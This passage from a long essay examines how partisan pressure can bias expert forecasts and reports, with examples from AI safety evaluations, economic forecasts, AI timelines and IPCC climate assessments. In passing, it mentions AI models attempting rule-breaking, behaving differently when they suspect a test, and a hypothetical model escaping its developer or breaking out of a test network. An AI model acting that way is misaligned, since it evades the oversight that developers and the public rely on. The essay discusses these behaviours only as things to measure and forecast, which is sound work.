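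A company could publish the first headline to reassure legislators, and a campaigner could publish the third to alarm them, and both would be telling the truth. Each count has a legitimate use. A customer can use the share of runs to judge how often to expect trouble, while a security team can use the share of tasks to judge how many different situations it has to guard against. Leaving out the runs where a model suspected a test makes sense if suspicion made it behave well, but it might have behaved well in some of those runs anyway. The count of successful attempts partly measures the model's skill, so it could rise because the new model is more capable, even if it is no more inclined to break rules.

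The first headline is also less certain than it looks. If the company treats all 1,000 runs as independent, the drop of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.9 points and is barely statistically significant. But the old model's 60 attempts came from only 15 tasks. If the company treats each task as one observation, the margin grows to about 3.1 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

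### Checks to run before anyone sees the answer

The evaluators' first job is to make the question precise. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reexamined a project in which 29 teams used the same data to study racial bias among soccer referees and got very different answers. They concluded that the answers differed mainly because the research question was unclear. In the office example, "Is the new model safer?" allows all four headlines. "How often will the new model try to break a rule in ordinary use?" rules out the last two and draws attention to whether models behave differently when they suspect a test.

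Next, the evaluators should hide anything that could reveal which answer someone would like. Graders should see both models' transcripts mixed together and labeled with random codes. The analysts should write and test their programs with the models' names scrambled, and unscramble them only when the programs are final. Otherwise the analysts may search harder for mistakes when they dislike the result.

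Outside experts judging the finished evaluation can give one estimate before they learn who produced it and another afterward. The source may be relevant, so the estimates can reasonably differ, but the expert should have to justify the difference. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a serious incident at 12% after reading an anonymous evaluation, and at 20% after learning that Anthropic wrote it. That change is justified only if Anthropic's authorship is about 1.8 times as probable when an incident is coming as when one isn't. Some experts will recognize a company's style, so the organizers should ask experts to guess the source and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different estimates.

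Preregistration means publishing an analysis method before seeing the results. For the office tests, the evaluators would register their main way of counting misbehavior, their rule for runs in which a model suspects it is being tested, the number of runs, and whether the unit of analysis is the run or the task. They can change the plan if something goes wrong, but they have to label the change and report the results under both the original and the revised plan.

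Preregistration does little good if the plan is vague. The immigration teams had registered their models, but Borjas and Breznau note that many plans lacked the detail needed to match them fully to the models the teams ran. Even when a plan is detailed, politics may influence which method an analyst registers. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* describes how the same variable can have a significant positive effect in some standard models and a significant negative one in others. Preregistration usually begins with one chosen model, so readers learn which model the researchers picked but not what results the alternatives would have produced.

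For that reason, at least two teams with opposing expectations should analyze the same data. Each should record in advance which result it expects and who would benefit from it. The beneficiary may not be obvious, because an AI company might gain from either a reassuring result or an alarming one. Two or three teams are far too few to measure bias, as the nine anti-immigration teams showed, but they can identify the choices that matter. If the teams disagree, they can swap one choice at a time until their results match.

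Before unscrambling the names, the teams should also agree on a list of reasonable analyses and run them all. In the office example, they might count attempts or successes, use runs or tasks as the unit, and keep or drop the runs where a model suspected a test, which gives eight versions. The new model looks better in one and worse in seven, but that tally doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, because all eight versions reuse the same 100 attempts and either side could add more by making small changes to its favorite.

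Borjas and Breznau warn that AI may make it much easier for researchers to search for an analysis that gives the answer they want. An automatic log of every analysis, including those run by an AI assistant, would at least let readers see how long the search took. Evaluators should publish the full range of results and identify which choices reverse the conclusion. Here, if we start from the count that makes the new model look safer, changing any one of the three choices makes it look more dangerous.

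## Scoring forecasts for partisan error

The immigration teams could keep disputing their results because nobody knows the true effect. Forecasts are easier to check because the event eventually happens or doesn't. If politics biases a group of forecasters, their errors should be mostly in one direction, and anyone with enough outcomes can test for that.

### Growth forecasts and the president's party

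The best measurement of partisan error in forecasts comes from economics. The Wall Street Journal regularly asks economists at banks, consulting firms and universities for forecasts, and publishes their names with their answers. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used the names to look up the forecasters' politics. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy) 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic ones did, and were less accurate. In an article for The Conversation, Lakdawala puts this gap at roughly 10% to 15% of average growth.

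The researchers searched records of political donations, voter registrations and work for partisan groups, and could identify the party of 122 of the more than 300 forecasters. In conference slides for an earlier version of the study, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) explain that they counted donations only if more than 80% went to one party. They excluded people who had given to both parties or whose records conflicted, leaving 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans at that stage. The method therefore compares economists with a clear party affiliation, and the partisan gap may be smaller among the rest.

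The slides also give the average forecasts of growth two quarters ahead, from 1986 to 2023:

| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Under Democratic presidents | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Under Republican presidents | 2.68% | 3.11% |

Democrats forecast almost the same growth whoever was president, while Republicans forecast nearly half a percentage point more under Republican presidents. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain this, since it should also have made Democrats more optimistic under Clinton, Obama and Biden. Kay and colleagues think the reason is tax cuts, which Republican economists expect to raise growth more than Democratic economists do. Using Google search data, they found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news.

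If this explanation is right, the Republican economists published what they believed, and an anonymous survey would have found the same gap. The search data can't fully settle this, because tax cuts are often in the news when a Republican president is promoting them, which is also when an economist who wanted to help the president would shade a forecast upward.

The accuracy result is less secure than the gap. In the 2023 version, the gap remained when any one president was excluded from the data. But everyone's errors were about twice as large under Republican presidents, partly because the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic both began under one. Growth in those years fell far below nearly all forecasts, so forecasters who had predicted higher growth had larger errors. In the simplest comparison, the extra Republican error was 0.27 points with a standard error of 0.39, which is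 statistically indistinguishable from zero. A comparison that allowed for differences between individual forecasters and between months gave 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.07, which is statistically significant.

Kay and colleagues found no such gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. They explain this with a model in which each forecaster averages a prior belief with the incoming data, and relies more on the prior when the data are noisy. GDP is harder to forecast than the other three, so the model implies that priors affect GDP forecasts more. Suppose one economist expects 3% growth after a tax cut, another expects 2%, and the data point to 1.5%. If the data are good and each gives the prior a weight of only 10%, they forecast 1.65% and 1.55%. If the data are poor and the prior gets 40%, they forecast 2.1% and 1.7%, and the gap is four times as wide. The slides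 also report that Republicans did forecast higher inflation than Democrats when prices became unstable under Biden, which fits this model.

Households show a similar pattern. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper covering 12 American presidential elections, reports that people's expectations for the national economy reverse along party lines when the presidency changes hands, but their expectations for their own finances and jobs, which they know a great deal about, do not. Hardly any data exist on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so if the model also holds for AI, prior beliefs (including political ones) will influence those forecasts more than they influence GDP forecasts.

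Averaging the forecasts would not have removed the error, because Democrats' forecasts were not biased in the opposite direction. If the Democrats' forecasts were unbiased, the average forecast of a panel split evenly between the parties would still have been about 0.2 points too high under Republican presidents.

### The price of shading a forecast

GDP forecasts are single numbers, but most estimates of AI risk are probabilities, which need a different kind of score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

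Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she publishes 30%, she will score 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so her expected score is (0.3 × 0.49) + (0.7 × 0.09) = 0.21. If she publishes 10% to avoid sounding alarmist, she will score 0.81 or 0.01, and her expected score is 0.25, a worse score. A forecaster who believes q and publishes p adds (p − q)² to her expected score, so she expects to do best when p equals q. Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives her this reason to be honest. If the score were the absolute difference, she would expect 0.42 for publishing 30% and only 0.30 for publishing zero.

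However, the reward for honesty is small compared with luck. Seven times out of ten the event won't happen, and the forecaster who shaded her estimate will score 0.08 better than if she had been honest. The other three times she will score 0.32 worse. On average she loses 0.04 per question, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.18, so it takes about 84 independent questions for the expected penalty to reach two standard errors. Even with that many questions, the penalty would go undetected about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 170.

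| Believed | Published | Expected penalty per question | Questions to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.0025 | about 1,340 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | about 100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | about 1,960 |

Light shading therefore barely worsens a forecaster's score and is very hard to detect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On a test of that size, a forecaster who shaded all of her 30% beliefs would have to move them by at least about 8.5 percentage points for the effect on her score to reach two standard errors. The last row of the table matters most for rare disasters, because understating a danger tenfold barely changes the score when both probabilities are close to zero. A logarithmic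 score, which depends on the ratio between probabilities, penalizes that mistake more heavily, but detecting it still takes many questions.

These calculations also assume that someone knows the honest number, but an outsider usually doesn't. The outsider can collect the events a forecaster gave a 10% chance and count how many happened. If the honest figure was 30%, about 21 such events are enough for the gap to reach two standard errors. But a forecaster under political pressure would probably shade forecasts only on the few questions associated with a party, and it might take decades to collect 21 of those.

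By then the shaded number will already have influenced people. *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, a working paper about the Brexit referendum, models a forecaster who favors one side and must choose between lying to sway the vote and keeping a reputation for honesty. A lie of a few percentage points is unlikely to damage that reputation before polling day. Forecasters can also gain from exaggerating. In a 1999 study that Kay and colleagues cite in an early draft, Laster and colleagues found that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus.

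### Who was wrong about AI, and in which direction

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to err toward optimism, and only slightly. What they promised in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

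| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The scenario *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
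| Todd, August 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known, possibly too high |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, so a finding that progress beat expectations partly supports his own position. But he also publishes his misses, including a 7% chance of AI solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. These misses are less independent than they look in a list, because a single mistake could make a forecaster too low on many tests at once. Progress sped up after 2024, and Todd explains that he had often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

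Some forecasts were too low, but others were accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median answers for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 points too low.

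The 2022 tournament on existential risk allows a comparison between superforecasters and experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only 2.3% to AI reaching a gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

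Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

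### Current timelines

Forecasters have since revised their expectations by very different amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel polled between April 20 and May 11. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

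The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it assumes the milestone arrives this century, and the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only a 40% chance by 2050. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065, by which they gave a conditional 75%, puts the experts' even-odds date around 2057. The institute also asked when most of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, so that the answer could be scored. A panelist could think the system will probably exist in 2045 and still expect colleagues to deny it until 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about another of the panel's questions, objected that the institute's report had treated a forecast of the panel's opinion as a forecast of the event. The institute's team corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

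There are two reasons to suspect that these dates are too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" in past predictions, which tended to put such AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made. Both medians, 21 and 24 years off, fall in that range, though the pattern comes from a small dataset. The panel's short-range forecast also seems too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

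The largest revision came on November 10 from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the group's earliest forecast for AI that can replace the best AI researchers, and he gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

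Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their fastest model three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. An honest forecaster will see a 4% event about once in 25 tries, but such a result would also be expected if the model was wrong, and they list possible errors in it. The new forecast also has a weak point, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

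The two groups disagree. The institute's experts gave roughly a 20% chance (80% × 25%) of their milestone by 2039, and Lifland and colleagues give at least 35% to a more demanding one before 2028. Some of the difference may come from the six months between the surveys. We will be able to score the second forecast in about a year, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI down first. The dates for an AI researcher assume no such slowdown, so we couldn't score them if the pause that the same post calls for took place.

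### Nobody has matched AI forecasters to parties

Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute sort forecasters by occupation and track record. No published study seems to have compared Republican and Democratic forecasters' errors about AI, as Kay and colleagues did for GDP, so nobody knows whether those errors differ by party.

The general underestimate of AI progress doesn't show whether forecasters' errors are partisan either, because it has no obvious partisan direction. Someone who expects rapid progress may be an investor hoping for growth or a campaigner fearing disaster. The groups differ in other ways that could explain their errors, such as how closely they follow AI and whether they sell it.

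Without a full count, partisans can choose which misses to cite. Bolt (2026) used AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists' jobs to cast doubt on "AI doomerism" in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall. The article appeared a week after Sanders floated his ban. Hinton was wrong, but this was one forecast about employment. A writer on the other side could as easily cite the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad to declare their low extinction estimates worthless. A fair score includes every question a forecaster answered, or a sample chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the results.

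A proper study could copy the design of the GDP study. Researchers would compare how much Republican and Democratic forecasters changed their estimates after September 2026, when the danger from AI became more closely tied to a party. For comparison, they would also ask both groups about AI questions not tied to a party, such as next year's benchmark scores. Kay and colleagues used inflation and unemployment for the same purpose. If the two groups moved apart only on the questions tied to a party, politics would be the most likely explanation. The GDP study was possible only because the newspaper printed forecasters' names, so panelists in an anonymous survey of AI experts would have to state their party themselves.

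### What short-range questions say about extinction

An extinction forecast can't be scored in the usual way. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If humanity survives, the lowest forecast gets the best score, whether or not it was reasonable. Survival until 2100 would also be weak evidence about which forecast was right. In the institute's 2023 project, the worried group put the risk at 20% and the unworried group put it at 0.12%, so survival is 80% likely on one view and 99.88% likely on the other, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

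Short-range questions can test parts of the reasoning behind an extinction estimate, which usually combines the chance that very powerful AI arrives by some date, the chance that people then lose control of it, and the chance that this kills everyone. Benchmarks and timelines bear on the first step. Suppose the superforecasters who gave extinction a 0.38% chance in 2022 had put the probability of powerful AI at half what it should have been. Doubling that probability and leaving the other steps alone gives 0.76%, still well below the experts' 3%. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a good reason to raise their estimate somewhat, but the bigger disagreement must lie in the later steps, which no benchmark tests. Questions about attempted escapes or failed shutdowns come closer to testing those steps.

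In the tournament, the most accurate short-range forecasters did not agree about the long run. The institute found correlations near zero between accuracy on the 38 answered questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This is a weak test, because 38 is fewer than half the 84 questions needed to detect even heavy shading, and many of the 38 had nothing to do with AI. More questions will be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

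### Keeping a log of revisions

Scoring forecasts takes years, but a forecaster can let others inspect each revision immediately. *Objectivity*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists standards for American intelligence analysts that include independence from political considerations and a duty to explain any change in their judgments. Pangea Research's *ATS 7* adds that each report must state whether its main judgments match earlier published ones, depart from them or are the first on the subject.

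Here is an invented log for the question "Will an AI system escape its developer before 2030 and run for a month on computers it has acquired?"

| Date | Estimate | Reason for the entry | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2027 | 10% | First estimate, from past incidents and trends | |
| February 21 | 12% | Company insiders warn that containment is weak, though they may have commercial motives | 1.2 |
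| April 3 | 17% | A new model breaks out of a hardened test network | 1.5 |
| May 15 | 17% | A party leader calls the danger a hoax and gives no evidence | 1.0 |
| June 30 | 14% | Outside testers fail to defeat a new containment system | 0.8 |

The April ratio, for example, raises the odds from about 0.13 to 0.2, which is a probability of 17%. The May entry is worth recording even though the estimate didn't change. If it had dropped that week, the forecaster would have needed a reason other than the speech, and readers could have applied the same tests for political pressure that helped with the COVID-19 messages.

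A log should also separate updates due to events from updates due to changes in method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines along with two new ways of calculating them, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. If it had reported only the new dates, readers might have attributed the whole change to events.

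The entry should also specify the statistic. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) to be the authors' median forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

It helps to record events that would have changed the estimate but didn't happen. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that very fast progress might have meant models completing eight-hour tasks half the time by that August, but they had not reached that level. Forecasters rarely note such non-events, although a warning that fails to come true is evidence too. The wording has to be exact. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year.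 By the summer the prediction seemed to have clearly failed, but on a closer look the author found the case more ambiguous.

Once a log has enough entries, it can show whether a forecaster's revisions follow a pattern. A forecaster who expects to revise upward next month should revise upward now, so the direction of honest revisions shouldn't be predictable. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April, August and November 2026. If each revision was equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the group had been reacting too slowly. Ten in a row would be strong evidence. A series that changed direction whenever an election or a vote in Congress approached would suggest political pressure instead.

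Keeping a log can also make forecasters cling to their first number and adjust it only a little at a time. They can counter this by making a fresh estimate every few months without looking at the last one, then explaining any difference. A forecaster who can't safely publish a log can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. The forecaster can release the file years later, and anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the entries haven't been changed.

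## Writing a consensus report without shading it: climate science

Legislators get much of their scientific advice from reports that dozens of experts write together. Unlike a forecaster keeping a log, no single expert controls every word, and a committee can shade an estimate without any member intending to. In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, has published six full assessments, and the early ones are old enough to compare with what happened. Critics, mostly on the right, have long accused its authors of exaggerating the danger. Some historians and scientists think this accusation has helped push the authors into understating it.

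### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one, and fear overpredicting a danger more than underpredicting it. They called this "erring on the side of least drama."

Brysse and colleagues' best numerical evidence was sea level rise. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. The temperature record supports their argument less well. Warming stayed within the range of the 2001 projections, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred. They also cited a 2009 review, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, as independent confirmation of an earlier comparison by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, but Rahmstorf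 co-wrote both, and the two used much of the same data.

One of their case studies shows how a false alarm can make scientists cautious. In early 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical above the Arctic and warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf out of environmental ideology. A NASA spokesman responded that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell." The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and a hole did open in 2011 after an unusually long cold spell. But NASA would have had a better defense if it had stated a probability, because "could" can mean anything from 1% to 90%, which makes it impossible to say whether the 1992 warning was well calibrated.

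The other case is the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea level by 3 to 6 meters if it disintegrated over several centuries or more. By the time of the IPCC's 2007 report, observations had shown that parts of the ice were changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC could have used the models with a warning, collected rougher estimates from other methods, or labeled its total as a minimum. Instead, it assumed the ice would keep flowing into the sea at roughly its recent rate, and projected a total rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. Soon afterward, individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 meters.

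Several of the authors told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgment possible at the time. They had a respectable reason, since much of the newer work had not yet passed peer review. But leaving out a change because it is hard to estimate has the same effect on the total as estimating it at zero. A committee on AI risk would make the same mistake if it added up only the risks from accidents it knew how to model.

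The IPCC handled the problem better in 2021. It gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1 meter of sea level rise under very high emissions, and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters. Later research can also lower the estimated likelihood of the extreme case. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues found that one mechanism behind it, in which tall ice cliffs collapse one after another, may not threaten West Antarctica this century.

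It is harder to establish whether politics caused the caution. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that many of the IPCC scientists' best guesses had been more pessimistic than the published ones. That would be a gap between private and public estimates, but Shanklin was describing other people's beliefs. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that later authors had grown careful after the fossil fuel industry vilified Benjamin Santer, who led the 1995 chapter attributing warming to human activity.

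Brysse and colleagues did not think political attacks were the main cause, because the pattern is old and international. They pointed to geologists' resistance in the 1980s to the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, a question in which no industry or party had a stake. In their view, political attacks push scientists in a direction their professional habits already favor. That makes the effect of the attacks hard to isolate, since an author who softens a sentence may sincerely see it as good scientific manners.

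### The pressure to speak with one voice

A committee can also understate a risk by reporting only what all its members accept. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson give an example. Most experts on a committee think the answer to a question is between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so the committee reports that range and leaves out the higher estimate, although nobody has refuted it.

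Scientists on such committees often worry that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Some experts thought the West Antarctic ice might disintegrate fairly soon, some thought it would take a very long time, and others thought the data could not support any estimate. They could all accept that the ice would probably go eventually, so the report emphasized the long-term danger. The three writers found similar underestimates in assessments of acid rain and the ozone hole. They recommend that committees stop treating consensus as a goal and explain any real disagreement instead.

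Reporting only what most experts agree on leaves out the minority opinion. In climate science this has usually been the more alarming one, because the possible outcomes extend further on the high side. A committee made up mostly of people who expect an AI catastrophe could instead leave out the more reassuring opinion. If eight members thought the risk was between 10% and 50% and two thought it was one in a thousand, the committee would report 10% to 50%, and readers wouldn't learn that any member thought the risk was much lower.

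### Seepage and the warming "hiatus"

Political attack might also change what scientists choose to study and the words they use. *Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015) examined the years after 1998, when the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than before. Opponents of climate policy called this a "pause" in global warming. Climate scientists rejected the claim that warming had ended, but many adopted the word "pause" or "hiatus" and wrote papers to explain the slowdown.

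In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky gives two signs of seepage. Scientists adopt language or assumptions from outside their field or from a few dissenters within it, and in doing so they depart from their own earlier standards without a good reason. He suggests that scientists may play down a danger to avoid being stereotyped as alarmists. They may also overestimate how many people share a loudly expressed opinion, and underestimate how much repeated arguments affect them personally.

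The main evidence is that scientists treated fast and slow periods differently. Temperatures rose unusually quickly between 1992 and 2007, and Rahmstorf notes that this stretch departed further from the long-term trend than the slowdown did. Yet it prompted no comparable burst of papers and special journal issues about "catastrophic" warming. Several papers on the slowdown also opened by presenting it as a puzzle for climate science. One described it as "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming," though all of them concluded that human-caused warming was continuing.

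According to Lewandowsky's reply, Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, objected that research on natural variability was much older than the dispute, and that no climate scientist really thought the slowdown challenged the basic theory. Betts also found the fast warming of the 1990s unsurprising because it followed the cooling from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Lewandowsky answered that the eruption could not explain the whole period to 2007. But he accepted that governments had become more interested in forecasts for the next decade, which is an ordinary reason to study short-term changes.

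A stronger reply came in 2016 from John Fyfe and ten other climate scientists, in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*. They argued that the slowdown was real and that studying it had improved their understanding of how the Pacific Ocean affects global temperature. The group included Santer and Michael Mann, who had no obvious reason to help the opponents of climate policy who had attacked them for years.

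Lewandowsky agreed that the research had been useful, so the remaining dispute is mostly about wording and motive. "Pause" was a poor word for a period of continued warming, and it came from the political debate. The debate may also have made scientists study the slowdown more than it deserved, but nobody knows how many papers they would have written otherwise. Scientists faced political pressure in the other direction too. Rahmstorf recalls that the German government objected strongly to the word "hiatus" in an IPCC report.

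Some scientists say the attacks affect them. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky that he couldn't help thinking the attacks cause him "to water down what I say." This is a rare first-hand admission of possible shading, but Dessler gives no example of a statement he softened.

A committee can guard against this problem by deciding beforehand what counts as a surprise. It might investigate any result more than two standard errors above or below the trend, and describe both in equally strong language. If it calls disappointing scores from a new AI model a "plateau," it needs a similarly strong word for equally large gains above the trend.

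### The charge of alarmism

Some climate scientists have overestimated how fast the climate would change. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, an ice researcher at Cambridge, expected the Arctic Ocean to be free of summer ice by 2015 or 2016. Scientists usually define "ice-free" as less than 1 million square kilometers of ice, and more than 4 million remained in September 2016. Wadhams was far from the consensus, but news organizations quoted him widely.

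Arctic sea ice data also weaken part of the case for least drama. Brysse and colleagues cited the record lows of 2007 and 2012 as evidence that ice was vanishing faster than the models predicted. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice had shown no statistically significant decline over the previous 20 years, probably because natural variation had temporarily offset the warming. In 2012, observations would have shown that the models underestimated ice loss, but by 2025 they would have matched the models much better. The choice of end date can favor either side, as it did in the argument over the hiatus.

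The fullest comparison for temperature is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, published in late 2019 by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, four were too high and three were too low. Some of the misses came from wrong assumptions about future emissions, which depend on economics and policy. After they adjusted for those assumptions, 14 of the 17 matched. These results show no strong lean in either direction.

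| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1990: warming per decade | 0.3°C, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C | Roughly 0.2°C | Too high |
| NASA, 1992: Arctic ozone hole that spring | Possible, no probability given | No hole until 2011 | Cannot be scored |
| IPCC, 2001: sea level rise per year | Less than 2 mm | 3.3 mm from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Wadhams, 2012: Arctic summer ice | Gone by 2015 or 2016 | More than 4 million square km in 2016 | Too high |
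| 17 temperature projections, 1970 to 2007 | Varied | 10 matched, 4 too high, 3 too low | No clear lean |

Before its 2021 report, the IPCC found that several of the latest climate models warmed too much when researchers ran them on past conditions. Averaging all the models would have made the report's projections too high, and a body determined to alarm people could easily have found an excuse to do it. The IPCC instead used historical temperatures and other evidence to correct the projections, and published the lower figures.

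A more persistent complaint is that researchers pick assumptions that produce alarming results. In 2021, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie argued that thousands of papers had misused a scenario called RCP8.5, which assumes an enormous expansion of coal burning. Many papers presented it as "business as usual." Pielke and Ritchie had a good point, since the IPCC's 2021 report described such high emissions as unlikely given recent changes in the energy sector. But emissions grew fast in the 2000s, and Brysse and colleagues found that they followed the high-end scenarios, so RCP8.5 looked more reasonable when researchers adopted it. Researchers can also keep using an outdated assumption out of habit, or to compare new results with old ones, without intending to alarm anyone.

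In 2023, a week after Nature published his paper on how warming worsens California wildfires, the climate scientist Patrick Brown wrote in The Free Press that he had left out "the full truth" to get it accepted. He said he had focused on climate change and set aside other causes, such as forest management and people who start fires, because he believed that leading journals preferred a simple climate story.

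His paper is weaker evidence about the journal. Nature's editor, Magdalena Skipper, pointed out that the reviewers had raised the missing factors and that Brown had argued against including them. His co-author Steven Davis saw little evidence that the editors were biased. Brown shows that a researcher can shade a paper because he expects a penalty, but he never tested whether the penalty existed. To find out, someone would have to submit versions of the same paper with different conclusions, as the Norwegian researchers did with their invented studies of minorities.

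Opponents of climate policy have also quoted the late climatologist Stephen Schneider as admitting that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios." In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues reprint, he acknowledged a real temptation to exaggerate, but he described it as a conflict between being effective in the media and being honest, and he hoped scientists would be both.

Pressure has also come from the left. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which the left had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Two years later, the Democratic congressman Raúl Grijalva asked seven universities about the funding and correspondence of researchers who had questioned parts of the case for climate policy. One of the researchers was Pielke, who accepts that people are warming the planet but had testified that this did not explain the rising cost of disasters. Grijalva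 later conceded that asking for the correspondence had gone too far.

### The Energy Department's report

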